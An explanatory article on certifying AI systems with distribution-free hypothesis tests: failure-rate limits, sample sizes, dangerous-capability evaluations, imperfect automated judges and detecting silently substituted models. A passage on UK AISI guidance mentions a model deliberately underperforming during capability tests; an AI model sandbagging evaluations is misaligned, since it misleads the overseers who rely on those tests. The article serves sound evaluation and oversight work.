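# Certifying the behaviour of AI systems by statistical tests without distributional assumptions

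## How a hypothesis test can certify a system

A statistical certificate for an AI system is a statement about the system's behaviour that a developer or regulator issues after a finite number of tests, for instance that a chatbot fails in fewer than one in a hundred uses. Unlike an ordinary test report, it carries a guarantee about the testing procedure. The tester sets a limit in advance on how often the procedure may certify a system for which the statement is false, and can prove that this happens less often than the limit allows. The mathematics comes from hypothesis testing, the branch of statistics that turns data into decisions with known error rates.

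Regulation has created a demand for such certificates. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment before they reach the market, but Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, found that no major regulatory framework quantifies acceptable risk or specifies how to check that a system stays within it. Statistical tests could fill this gap, but their guarantees may fail if the assumptions behind them are false. Distribution-free tests are of interest because their guarantees hold for any probability distribution of the data and depend only on assumptions about how the tester sampled the data.

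In a simple example, a regulator wants to certify that a chatbot fails on fewer than 1% of the prompts its users send. The regulator draws 300 prompts at random from a large log of real use and gives each one to the chatbot in a new conversation. Human reviewers mark each answer as a pass or a failure, and the regulator certifies the chatbot if all 300 answers pass. The chatbot's true failure rate over the whole log is *p*.

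### The parts of a test

The vocabulary goes back to Neyman and Pearson's *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933). A simple hypothesis specifies one probability distribution for the data. "The failure rate is exactly 2%" is simple because, with random draws, it fixes the probability of every possible pattern of passes and failures. A composite hypothesis specifies a set of distributions. "The failure rate is 1% or more" is composite because it covers every rate from 1% to 100%. Certification tests the null hypothesis that the system lacks the property against the alternative hypothesis that it has the property. For the chatbot, the null is *p* ≥ 1% and the alternative is *p* < 1%. Both are composite, which causes much of the difficulty of certification, since the regulator needs protection against every way the system could be unsafe at once.

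A test is a rule for when to reject the null, and its rejection region is the set of possible data that lead to rejection. Rejecting the null means issuing the certificate. The regulator's rejection region contains a single outcome, 300 passes out of 300. A more lenient regulator might add the outcomes with one failure.

The level of a test is the largest probability of rejecting the null under any distribution in the null. A chatbot with failure rate *p* passes all 300 prompts with probability (1 − *p*)^300. This probability falls as *p* rises, so among unsafe chatbots it is largest at the limit of *p* = 1%. The level is therefore 0.99^300, or 4.9%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives 299 as the number of clean answers needed to keep this error below 5%.

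Power is the probability of rejecting the null under a given distribution in the alternative, here the chance that a chatbot which deserves the certificate receives it. It depends on how good the chatbot is:

| True failure rate | Chance of a certificate, no failures allowed | Chance of a certificate, one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 19.8% |
| 0.5% | 22.2% | 55.7% |
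| 0.1% | 74.1% | 96.3% |
| 0.01% | 97.0% | 99.96% |

Allowing one failure makes good chatbots more likely to pass but quadruples the level. Every choice of region involves this trade-off, and total variation distance limits how much more likely a good chatbot can be to pass than a bad one. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. If one chatbot fails on 1% of prompts and another on 0.1%, the distance between them on a single prompt is 0.009. Over 300 prompts, the event that best separates them is "at most one failure", which has probability 96.3% for the better chatbot and 19.8% for the worse, so the distance is about 0.77.

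Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2026) recall in *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses* that, for any test between two such distributions, the two error probabilities add up to at least one minus this distance. This is because the distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event, and the test's rejection region is one such event. Here the two errors must sum to at least 23.5%. The lenient rule reaches that minimum (19.8% plus 3.7%), while the strict rule keeps wrongful certificates rare but has errors that sum to 30.8%.

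A regulator could ignore the chatbot, roll a twenty-sided die and certify on a twenty. This test has a level of 5%, but it is worthless because its power is also 5%. Larsson and colleagues therefore call a test nontrivial only if its lowest power over the alternative exceeds its level. The 300-prompt test, as first stated, does not qualify, because a chatbot at 0.999% is nearly impossible to tell from one at 1% and is certified barely more often. Every test of these two hypotheses has the same defect, because the alternative includes rates arbitrarily close to 1%. The regulator can avoid it by leaving a gap between the hypotheses and guaranteeing power only for chatbots at or below, say, 0.1%. The lowest power is then 74%, though this guarantee does not cover chatbots between 0.1% and 1%.

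The level is also easy to misread. It bounds the chance that an unsafe system obtains a certificate, but the share of certified systems that are unsafe also depends on which systems are submitted. Neyman and Pearson wanted rules of behaviour that would not lead their users wrong too often in the long run, and did not hope to learn from a test whether each separate hypothesis is true. Suppose 1,000 chatbots are submitted, of which 900 are unsafe, with a failure rate of exactly 1%, and 100 are safe, with a failure rate of 0.1%. The strict rule will certify about 44 of the unsafe chatbots and 74 of the safe ones, so more than a third of the certificates are undeserved even though the level is below 5%.

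### Why the null hypothesis is "unsafe"

In much everyday testing, the tester instead presumes that nothing is wrong, looks for evidence of a fault, and reports that there was no significant evidence. Suppose the regulator did this, taking "the failure rate is at most 1%" as the null hypothesis and passing a chatbot unless the data reject that hypothesis at the 5% level. With 300 prompts, rejection would take at least seven failures, and a chatbot that fails at 2%, twice the limit, would pass 61% of the time. With only ten prompts, rejection would take at least two failures, and the same chatbot would pass 98% of the time, so a developer could make a faulty chatbot more likely to pass by testing it less.

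If the null hypothesis is that a chatbot is unsafe, ten clean answers are not enough to certify it. A chatbot with a failure rate at the 1% limit gives ten clean answers about 90% of the time, so a test on ten prompts can meet a 5% significance level only by certifying a random fraction of the chatbots that answer cleanly, which reduces its power. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to language models. Its null hypothesis is that the failure rate is at or above the tolerance, so a false rejection certifies an unreliable model, and a failure to reject can withhold certification from a reliable one.

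Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, makes the same point about claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original. A small enough evaluation detects no difference between any two models, so failing to detect one does not establish that they match. To establish equivalence, a test must reject the null hypothesis that the models differ by at least some margin. None of the 16 published equivalence claims Singh audited had stated such a margin in advance.

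A test with no failures can be strong evidence that a system meets one limit on its failure rate and almost no evidence that it meets a stricter one. Kaur's figures include a public benchmark of 313 harmful prompts, close in size to the chatbot test. A model that does harm on one prompt in a thousand would pass this benchmark without a failure 73% of the time. The benchmark is adequate for a limit of 1% but far too small for a limit of 0.1%, and the ​statement "no harmful outputs observed" does not distinguish between the two.

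The choice of which error to bound more tightly depends on which does more harm, and that can't be determined by mathematics alone. Neyman and Pearson compared it to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should need to convict, where the answer depends on whether it is worse to punish an innocent man or free a guilty one. Those who certify systems usually judge that releasing an unsafe system does more harm than delaying a safe one. A regulator who wanted to fine a developer for selling an unsafe chatbot would have good reason to reverse the null hypothesis and presume the system safe unless the evidence showed otherwise.

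### What the tester has to assume

The figure of 4.9% depends on the 300 prompts being independent random draws from the log. This is a sampling assumption, an assumption about how test cases are drawn, and the tester can make it true by design. Survey statisticians call reasoning that rests on it design-based inference. Aronow, Jang and Offer-Westort (2025), in *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach*, contrast this approach, where the randomness lies in the researcher's own selection of cases, with model-based inference, where it comes from a supposed error term or an imaginary infinite population. The proof for the chatbot test needs no randomness beyond the regulator's random number generator. Even if the chatbot's failures cluster on one topic or follow some pattern nobody has noticed, the number of failures among the random draws has the same probability distribution, determined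 by *p* alone.

"By design" does not mean "automatically", and there are several ways to get the design wrong:

- Many benchmarks consist of variations on a few templates, and answers within a family tend to pass or fail together. By the standard correction that Kaur applies, 300 prompts in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each family, carry roughly the information of 158 independent ones. The chance of certifying a chatbot at the limit then rises from 5% to something like 20%.
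- Asking one question may alter the answer to the next. Aronow and colleagues point out that even ordinary surveys quietly assume that it makes no difference who else the researcher asks, or in what order. The fresh conversation for each prompt serves this purpose, provided the chatbot really keeps no memory between them.
- The scoring may be wrong. If another language model marks the answers and misses half of all failures, a chatbot at 2% looks like one at 1%. Feng and colleagues deal with this by measuring the judge's error rates on a sample that people have labelled, and moving the threshold for a certificate accordingly.

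The sample also determines which population the certificate covers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Similarly, random draws from the log support a claim about the log, but they support a claim about next year's users only if something links the two.

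A contingent modelling assumption is an assumption about the data or the system that could be false and that the tester cannot make true. The most common one about data is that they follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows what happens when evaluators apply the usual bell-curve error bar to small tests. The bar's width depends on the observed failure rate, so if a chatbot passes all 300 tests, the width is zero, as if it were certain that the chatbot never fails. The exact calculation from the sampling assumption gives an upper limit of 0.99% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. The error is smaller in less extreme cases. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time.

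The chatbot test doesn't need a bell curve because its probabilities can be calculated exactly, but other proposals do. Levy and Perl build their certificate on a tool called RoMA, which disturbs an input at random many times and records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer each time. It then fits a bell curve to these scores and uses the curve to estimate the probability that a score crosses a danger threshold. This gives a probability even for failures too rare to appear in the sample. But when the disturbances are typing errors fed to a language model, the scores often fail a statistical check for the bell shape, and Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee is then lost. The estimates can still be good. In one exhaustive comparison they came within 0.17 percentage points of the true value, though this doesn't limit how large the error could be in other cases.

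Passing the check does not restore the guarantee either. The check takes the bell shape as its null hypothesis, so passing means only that the data showed no clear departure from it, as in the reversed test described on the previous pages. A modest sample is least likely to reveal a departure far out in the tail, where the dangerous scores lie. Modelling assumptions can still be reasonable. NIST recommends a family of statistical models that require more assumptions than plain averages but give more precise answers when they fit, along with some means of checking the fit. But if a certificate depends on such a model and the model is wrong, nobody has bounded the certificate's error rate.

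Assumptions about how the system is built cannot be taken for granted either, at least in a black-box test, where the tester sees only inputs and outputs. If the regulator knew that the chatbot treats every rewording of a prompt alike, 300 prompts could stand for many thousands, but the regulator cannot establish this from the 300 answers. An engineer with access to the internals can sometimes prove such properties, but Levy and Perl put the limit of these formal methods at networks of a few thousand neurons, and commercial developers rarely share the internals.

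The question is then which claims about a system a tester can certify at a stated significance level, with power above that level, assuming only how the data are sampled.

### Three possible answers

Sometimes there is a best test. Statisticians call a test uniformly most powerful if, among all tests of its level, it has the highest power at every distribution in the alternative at once. The limit on the chatbot's failure rate is such a case. Fewer failures always favour a lower rate over a higher one, whichever two rates the regulator compares, so the region that is best against a chatbot at 0.5% is also best against one at 0.1%. (The Neyman-Pearson lemma, which identifies the best test between two simple hypotheses, supplies the proof.)

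For other claims, valid tests exist but none is best. According to *Neyman-Pearson lemma for Bayes factors* (Fowlie, 2021), the optimal test for composite hypotheses generally depends on the unknown values in the alternative. Suppose the old chatbot failed at exactly 2%, and the developer wants to certify that an update has changed the rate in either direction. At the old rate, 300 prompts would produce six failures on average. The best test for catching an improvement rejects the old rate when there are very few failures, and the best test for catching a deterioration rejects it when there are many. A tester can split the permitted error between the two ends and still have a valid test, but it will be weaker against each kind of change than the test designed for that change, so somebody has to decide which change matters more.

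For some claims, no valid test does better than the twenty-sided die. The following example is adapted from one that Larsson and colleagues take from the statistician Aad van der Vaart. A chatbot is asked for a random number between 0 and 1, with unlimited digits. It either draws one evenly from the whole interval or always returns the same stored number, which nobody outside knows. The developer wants to certify that it draws at random, and the tester sees one output.

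A test assigns to each possible number a probability of issuing the certificate. The level is the highest of these probabilities, because a chatbot that repeats a stored number may have stored the one most likely to be certified. A chatbot that draws at random is certified with the average probability, so the power is the average and can never exceed the level. Yet the total variation distance between the random chatbot and any one of the repeating ones is 1, the largest possible. A tester who knew a repeating chatbot's number in advance could easily tell it from the random one. The test fails because it has to rule out all the repeating chatbots at once, and Larsson and colleagues give the general condition under which this happens.

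Two outputs from the same chatbot would be enough to tell whether it is repeating or random, because a repeating chatbot returns the same number twice and a random one almost surely does not. A proof that no test works therefore applies to a particular claim combined with a particular way of collecting data, and a regulator who encounters one should first check whether collecting data differently would make a test possible. For some claims, no way of collecting data does, however many cases the tester examines. The regulator must then accept a weaker claim or rely on an assumption that might be false.

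## Showing that a failure rate is below a limit

Suppose a developer claims that its model shows a dangerous capability, such as breaking into a protected computer, in fewer than 1% of independent trials. In each trial, the tester draws a task at random from an agreed collection, gives it to a fresh copy of the model and records the result. A trial counts as a failure if the model completes the task, because that counts against the developer's claim. The true failure rate is *p*, and the null hypothesis is that *p* is 1% or more.

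Showing that a failure rate is below a limit is the easiest problem in certification, because a best test exists and its only assumption is about how the tester draws the tasks. The proof covers two exact failure rates first, then all rates, and finally any other differences between models.

### The best test between two exact rates

Suppose for now that the model's failure rate is either exactly 1% or exactly 0.1%, so that both hypotheses are simple, and that the tester runs 299 trials. Neyman and Pearson solved problems of this kind in 1933 using the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed data under the alternative divided by their probability under the null. Take a test that issues the certificate whenever this ratio is above some cut-off and withholds it whenever the ratio is below. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no test of the same or a lower level has more power.

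Lehmann and Romano, in *Testing Statistical Hypotheses*, compare the tester to a buyer on a limited budget, who ranks goods by their value per dollar. Each possible outcome has a price, which is its probability under the null, because including it in the rejection region uses up that much of the level. It also has a value, its probability under the alternative, because including it adds that much power. For the 299 trials the prices and values are:

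| Failures in 299 trials | Price (probability at a rate of 1%) | Value (probability at a rate of 0.1%) | Value divided by price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.95% | 74.1% | 15 |
| 1 | 15.0% | 22.2% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 22.5% | 3.3% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 22.5% | 0.3% | 0.015 |

With a budget of 5%, the tester can afford the outcome with no failures and almost nothing else.

The proof of the lemma is short. Let φ(x) be the probability that the likelihood-ratio test issues a certificate when the data are x, and let φ*(x) be the same probability for a rival test whose level is no higher. Let P₀(x) and P₁(x) be the probabilities of x under the null and the alternative, and let *k* be the cut-off. Now consider the product

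(φ(x) − φ*(x)) × (P₁(x) − *k*P₀(x)).

It is never negative. If the ratio P₁(x)/P₀(x) is above *k*, then φ(x) is 1, which no rival can exceed, so neither factor is negative. If the ratio is below *k*, then φ(x) is 0 and neither factor is positive. If the ratio equals *k*, the second factor is zero. Adding up the products over all possible data therefore gives

(power of φ − power of φ*) − *k* × (level of φ − level of φ*) ≥ 0.

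The rival test's level is no higher than that of φ, so the second bracket is at least zero, and φ is therefore at least as powerful as the rival test.

Because the number of failures is a whole number, the test cannot reach a level of exactly 5% without randomization. A model whose failure rate is at the limit has a 4.95% chance of passing 299 trials with no failures. To use the remaining 0.05 percentage points, the tester would have to certify a random 0.3% of the models that fail once. Lehmann and Romano remark that practitioners usually find such randomization unacceptable and settle for a level that they can reach exactly. The 299-trial test is the best test at the 4.95% level.

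### One test for every lower rate

A real tester doesn't know what the failure rate would be if the model were safe. Fortunately it makes no difference to the choice of test. Let p₀ be the limit and p₁ any lower rate. If *m* of *n* trials are failures, the likelihood ratio is

(p₁/p₀)^m × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))^(n − m).

The first fraction is below one and the second is above one, so each additional failure makes the ratio smaller, whatever the value of p₁. Statisticians call this property a monotone likelihood ratio. Raising p₁ from 0.1% to 0.5% changes the values in the last column of the table but not their order, so the buyer picks the same goods.

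The Karlin-Rubin theorem turns this observation into a general result. If a family of distributions has a monotone likelihood ratio in some statistic, here the number of failures, then comparing that statistic with a cut-off gives a uniformly most powerful test of whether the rate is below a limit. The lecture notes *Most Powerful Tests, Size of Union-Intersection and Intersection-Union Tests, p-Values* (2020) list the normal, Poisson and binomial families among those with the property. (The binomial distribution is the distribution of the number of failures in a fixed number of independent trials.)

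The proof must also handle the composite null, since an unsafe model might fail at 1%, 5% or 50%. As with the chatbot, the count test is most likely to pass an unsafe model when the model's failure rate is exactly p₀, so if the test meets its level there, it meets it throughout the null. Any other valid test must also meet the level at p₀, and by the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no test that does so has more power than the count test at any failure rate below p₀.

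Not every family has this property. Lehmann and Romano give the example of the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. Shifting the curve to the right makes large values more likely, but an extremely large value is almost equally likely before and after the shift. It is therefore weaker evidence of a shift than a moderately large value, and the best test depends on the size of the shift the tester wants to detect.

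### Why the count is enough

A tester usually sees not only whether the model passed each trial but also a full transcript, which shows how long the model worked and how close it came to succeeding. Without further assumptions, no test can use this extra information to certify safe models more often from the same number of trials.

The argument comes from quality control. Lehmann and Romano consider a factory whose products are defective if some measurement, such as tensile strength, falls below a threshold, and they assume nothing about how the measurements are distributed. The best test counts the defective items and makes no other use of the measurements. It is called the sign test because it uses only the sign of the difference between each measurement and the threshold. *Lecture 14* (Mackey, Yan and Sesia, 2015) gives the same proof for the lifetimes of light bulbs. Lehmann and Romano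 add that the proof works for any set of outcomes the tester chooses to call defective, so it can be applied to transcripts.

Three things determine the distribution of a model's transcripts: the failure rate *p*, the distribution of transcripts among failures, and the distribution of transcripts among passes. For any safe model, with a failure rate p₁ below the limit p₀, we can define an unsafe counterpart that fails at a rate of exactly p₀ but has the same two distributions of transcripts among failures and among passes.

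The probability of a particular set of *n* transcripts with *m* failures is p^m × (1 − p)^(n − m), multiplied by the probability of each transcript given that it was a pass or a failure. These conditional probabilities are the same for both models, so they cancel in the likelihood ratio, leaving the formula from the previous section of the proof, which depends only on *m*. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best test between the safe model and its counterpart is therefore based on the number of failures.

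The count test is also valid against every other unsafe model, because the number of failures in independent random draws has a binomial distribution whatever the transcripts look like. Any other test must be valid against all unsafe models, including the counterpart, so it cannot have more power at the safe model than the count test. Since the count test is the same for every safe model, it is uniformly most powerful as well as distribution-free.

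Suppose the model passes all 299 trials but almost breaks into the computer in 40 of them. The best distribution-free test of the 1% claim takes no account of these near misses, because a model that often comes close to breaking in could still have any failure rate. A regulator who thinks near misses matter should count them as failures from the start, which changes the claim being tested but not the mathematics.

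Any test that certifies safe models more often from the same 299 draws must either exceed its level for some unsafe model or assume that no such model exists. The RoMA tool, which Levy and Perl use, relies on such an assumption when it fits a bell curve to confidence scores. If the curve is right, scores far from the danger threshold carry extra information, but the gain in power comes entirely from assuming the curve.

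### How many trials a certificate needs

If the tester allows no failures, the calculation from the chatbot example, at a level of 5%, gives 299 trials for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%, or roughly three divided by the limit. Allowing some failures requires more trials but gives safe models a better chance:

| Limit | Failures allowed | Trials | Chance of passing at half the limit | Chance of passing at a tenth of the limit |
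|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1% | 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 1% | 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |

The 299-trial test is the best test, but it is still hard to pass. For a model with a true failure rate of 0.5% to have a four-in-five chance of passing, the tester would need to run about 1,940 trials and allow up to twelve failures. A developer who expects to pass only narrowly should plan for a long test.

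The tester has to choose a row of the table before starting. Suppose a developer plans 299 trials, sees one failure, and then continues to 473 trials, hoping for no more. This procedure would certify a model at the 1% limit 7.6% of the time, even though either design alone would do so less than 5% of the time.

The tester doesn't have to choose a limit in advance if they report an upper confidence bound, which is the smallest limit that the data would support. It is found by running the test for every possible limit. Lehmann and Romano's example is the probability that a batch of polio vaccine contains live virus. For 299 trials without a failure the bound is just under 1%, and with one failure it is 1.58%. Whatever the true rate, the bound falls below it at most 5% of the time, so regulators with different limits can all use the same report.

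Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, apply this theory to claims that a model lacks a capability. They observe that current evaluations readily produce evidence that a model can do something, but seldom rigorous evidence that it can't do it at a rate that matters for policy. They derive exact tests and power curves for any number of trials, apply them to published data, and find that several widely cited evaluations had too little power for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. For example, 50 trials without a success leave an upper bound of 5.8% on the success rate, which is too high to support a claim of "below 1%".

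In other cases there is no stated threshold for the test results. The forum post *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* discusses OpenAI's biological tests of o3, an earlier model. OpenAI observed o3 approaching the top of the scale on one test, and o3 matched or outperformed human experts on the others. OpenAI nevertheless judged the model to be below its high-risk threshold, without explaining which results would have changed this judgment. More trials would not have helped, because nobody had stated the hypothesis they were meant to reject.

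Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose saving trials with the sequential probability ratio test. The tester updates the likelihood ratio after every trial and stops when it is high enough to certify or low enough to refuse. If the two rates are 1% and 0.1%, each pass multiplies the ratio by about 1.009 and each failure divides it by ten. Suppose the tester certifies when the ratio reaches 20 and refuses when it falls to 1/20. If the model's failure rate is at or above the limit, the ratio does not grow on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

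A model with no failures passes this test after 332 trials, and one early failure postpones the certificate to trial 587. A model whose true failure rate is 0.1% passes about 98% of the time, and the test takes about 420 trials on average. A test with a fixed number of trials needs 628 for similar power. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi put the average saving at up to 40% when the capability is absent. The count test is the best among tests with a fixed number of trials, which is consistent with these savings because this test can stop early. The savings depend on following the stopping rule, and a tester who wants to stop at will needs other methods.

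Evaluators often test for many capabilities at once, and Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give two standard corrections for this. The simpler one, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error among the tests. With ten capabilities and a separate certificate for each, every test must have a level of 0.5% instead of 5%, which raises the number of failure-free trials from 299 to 528 per capability. The Simes correction is less strict but requires conditions on how the results depend on each other. If the developer wants only one certificate, stating that all ten failure rates are below 1%, no correction is necessary. The model must pass all ten tests to get this certificate. If the certificate would be false, at least one capability has a failure rate of 1% or more, and the model passes the test for that capability at most 5% of the time.

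### Automated judges that make mistakes

All these figures assume that somebody can tell a pass from a failure. Human experts may take an hour over a long transcript, so evaluators often use a second language model as a judge. Two numbers describe the judge: its catch rate, the share of real failures that it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of good answers that it flags by mistake. A model at the limit p₀ then has a flagged rate of

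false-alarm rate + (catch rate − false-alarm rate) × p₀.

To correct for the judge's mistakes, Feng and colleagues estimate both numbers from a small human-labelled sample and put them into this formula. From the result they subtract a margin for chance error in the judged sample and in both estimates, and they certify the model if its flagged rate is below what remains. A smaller labelled sample widens the margin, so they certify fewer models.

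They first tried the method on simulated data, with a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. They then tried it on real models. In two experiments, small language models classified online comments as toxic or hateful, and a larger model judged their decisions. In another, judges rated the safety of answers from Alpaca-7B, an older chatbot. Across 1,000 repetitions of each experiment, the rate of wrongful certificates stayed at about the intended 5%. The method certified reliable models considerably more often than a test on the human labels alone when the judge was good, but did worse than that test when the judge was poor.

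Prediction-powered inference was usually more powerful than Feng and colleagues' method. It starts from the failure rate in the small, human-labelled sample and adjusts it by the difference between the rates at which the judge flags failures in the large and small samples. Feng and colleagues accept some loss of power to get an explicit description of the judge's errors, which helps in choosing a judge. None of the practical methods matched an ideal test that uses the judge's exact error rates.

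Feng and colleagues also derive a condition for when the judge is worth using, which requires a more accurate judge when the model's true failure rate is lower. Suppose the limit is 25% and the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of good answers. By their condition, using the judge is better than using the human labels alone if the model's true failure rate is 20%, but worse if it is 10%.

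One of their examples shows how an unlucky labelled sample can lead to a wrongful certificate. A classifier was wrong 41% of the time, against a limit of 30%. In a sample of only 25 labelled posts, the judge seemed to catch every error but also to flag 53% of correct decisions. The correction therefore implied that the judge would flag 67% of decisions if the classifier's error rate were exactly 30%. The judge actually flagged 45%, which was low enough for the classifier to be certified. It would not have been certified on the human labels alone, which gave an error rate of 32%.

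The experiments used much higher limits than safety claims usually need, and the method works poorly at low limits. Suppose the limit is 1% and the judge catches 90% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The judge would then flag 5.85% of answers from a model at the limit and 5% from a model that never fails. This difference is less than one percentage point, whereas an estimate of the false-alarm rate from 100 human labels has a standard error of about two points. A random sample of 100 answers from a model at the limit would also contain only one failure on average, far too few to estimate a catch rate. In this situation it is better to have people label 299 answers and not use the judge.

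The guarantee is also weaker than the count test's. Feng and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrongful certificate is at most 5% plus an error term that shrinks as the samples grow. The proof uses a bell-curve approximation, which they acknowledge may lose precision when failures are rare. They suggest exact binomial bounds as a remedy.

Two count tests can be combined into an exact test that allows for an imperfect judge. People recheck every answer the judge flags, so false alarms do not affect the result. The tester gives the judge 14 known failures and requires it to catch them all, which a judge with a catch rate below 80% would do less than 5% of the time. The model must then complete 373 trials without a confirmed failure. If the judge catches at least 80% of failures, a model at the 1% limit produces confirmed failures at a rate of at least 0.8% and has just under a 5% chance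 of completing the trials without one. An unsafe model therefore obtains the certificate less than 5% of the time, whether or not the judge's catch rate reaches 80%.

The 14 failures are hard to find because they have to be a random sample of this model's own failures. At a failure rate of 1%, people would need to read about 1,400 answers to find them. A tester could use failures from other models instead, but would then be assuming that the judge recognises this model's failures equally well. That assumption might well be wrong for a new model that fails in unfamiliar ways.

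### Defining the domain of use

The count test needs independent draws from a defined domain. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, proposed basing AI certification in Europe on such draws. They objected that the EU AI Act, then still a draft, demanded a great deal of documentation but no testable level of quality. Their alternative combined a definition of the application domain from which someone could draw random cases, minimum performance requirements derived from a risk analysis, and a statistical test on independent random samples.

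Nessler and colleagues ask for a description, in words, of how one would collect a single random case, because they acknowledge that nobody can write down a probability distribution over everything that might happen in a realistic application. For a medical system, the description might specify the X-ray machine, how patients should position themselves and which patients the system is for. It should be clear enough that independent engineers who know the field would understand it the same way. A certificate for one domain doesn't carry over to another, just as a knife that rarely fails in European home kitchens may fail more often in commercial kitchens.

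Nessler and colleagues also reject fixed test sets for certification. Once a test set has commercial value, information about it is likely to influence training, through the data or through what the engineers know. The tester should therefore draw the cases after training has finished. They allow some departures from simple random sampling if a precise mathematical argument justifies them. For example, the tester could draw more cases from critical regions and reweight the results. The count test is optimal among tests that use simple random draws, so a well-designed scheme of this kind could need fewer trials.

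Suppose the domain is a finite bank of 1,000 tasks and the model's result on each task never varies. A tester who draws tasks without repeats needs only 258 passes in a row to certify that the model fails on fewer than ten of the 1,000. Lehmann and Romano show that counting failures is uniformly most powerful here too. The certificate covers only the tasks in the bank.

This restriction is serious for dangerous capabilities. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a score on a standardised set predicts performance on other questions from the same set, but a model may perform much better on real tasks, which do not come from standardised sets. People who want to misuse a model choose the tasks and prompts that work best, so their requests are not a random sample.

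The tester's technique also matters. A count of failures in 299 trials is evidence about the model as the testers prompted it, and a more skilful tester may face a different value of *p*. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes how a developer might argue that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous. Besides test results, it asks for reasons to think that the testers drew out the model's full abilities and that the model was not deliberately underperforming. It also considers such arguments less convincing as results approach the danger threshold.

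### Who sets the limit

The EU AI Act became law in 2024 without the numerical requirements that Nessler and colleagues had asked for. According to Levy and Perl, the Act's articles on risk management and on accuracy and robustness require documentation but do not specify what form the evidence should take.

Levy and Perl propose that a public authority should fix both the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to before any testing begins. Engineers cannot derive the acceptable probability from the system, because it depends on how much harm a society will tolerate in return for the benefits. Levy and Perl compare it to a speed limit, where society implicitly accepts some accidents for the sake of mobility. Aviation has an explicit limit of one failure in a billion hours for critical functions such as flight control, though the tests described here cannot establish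 rates that far below one in a thousand.

A limit on the failure rate that sounds strict may be too loose if people can make many attempts. If a model shows a dangerous capability in 1% of independent trials, someone who makes 100 such attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. When a single success is enough to do the damage, the regulator should base the limit on the number of attempts a determined person could make. Keeping the chance of any success in 100 attempts to 5% requires a limit of about 0.05% per attempt, and a developer would need about 5,800 trials without a failure to certify that limit.

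## Checking whether a model has changed

A certificate covers only the model that the tester examined, and a customer who uses a model through an online service cannot see whether the provider still runs the same one. Providers can save money by switching to a smaller model or by quantizing the original, which means storing its numbers at lower precision. Resellers, who pass requests on to other companies' models, can charge for an expensive model and serve a cheap one. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 45.8% of 24 resellers' endpoints (the addresses customers send requests to) failed an identity check. In one case, customers who asked for GPT-5 got GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

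The simplest check tracks a single number, such as an average score. Suppose a customer scores a service's answers out of 100, and the average over a long period was 60. The customer then scores 100 new answers. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the new average has a standard error of 2 points, and with this many scores its distribution is close to a bell curve. The null hypothesis is that the true average is still 60. The customer wants a test at the 5% level with a good chance of detecting a shift of 5 points, or 2.5 standard errors, in either direction.

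### Why no test is best in both directions

If the customer feared only a rise, a single test would be best against every higher average, as with the failure rate. At a level of 5%, it would raise the alarm above 63.3. If the customer feared only a fall, the best test at that level would raise the alarm below 56.7.

No test can be uniformly most powerful here, because it would have to match the power of the upper test after a rise and of the lower test after a fall, and each of these best tests is essentially unique. If another test has the same level and power as the best one, the products in the proof of the Neyman-Pearson lemma add up to zero, and since none of them is negative, each must be zero. The two tests therefore make the same decision wherever the likelihood ratio differs from the cut-off, which for a bell curve is everywhere except a single point of probability zero. To match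 the best power after a rise, a test must therefore reject above 63.3 and nowhere else, which rules out the rejections below 56.7 that it would need to match the best power after a fall.

Neyman and Pearson met this problem in 1933, when they used normal populations as their first illustration. The customer can still build valid tests, and the following four all have a level of 5%:

| The customer raises the alarm if the average is | Chance of an alarm after a rise to 65 | Chance of an alarm after a fall to 55 |
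|---|---|---|
| above 63.3 | 80% | 0.002% |
| below 56.7 | 0.002% | 80% |
| above 63.9 or below 56.1 | 71% | 71% |
| above 64.7 or below 56.5 | 57% | 77% |

A customer who guesses the wrong direction does worse than one who ignores the data. Splitting the permitted error evenly between the tails avoids this, but the customer then needs about 126 answers instead of 99 to reach 80% power in both directions.

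The customer's difficulty is that several alternatives matter and they have different best tests. Koning (2026) proved in *How e-values generalize hypothesis testing* that a most powerful test always exists if the alternative is a single distribution, whatever distributions the null contains. A tester who can name exactly one way the model may have changed therefore has a best test, though it may be useless. For example, the chatbot that either draws random numbers or repeats a stored one is a case with a single alternative, and there the best test has no more power than its level.

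### Substitutes for a best test

Statisticians have several ways of choosing a test. All of them keep the level at 5%, so the choice does not affect the test's validity, but each involves a judgement about which changes matter.

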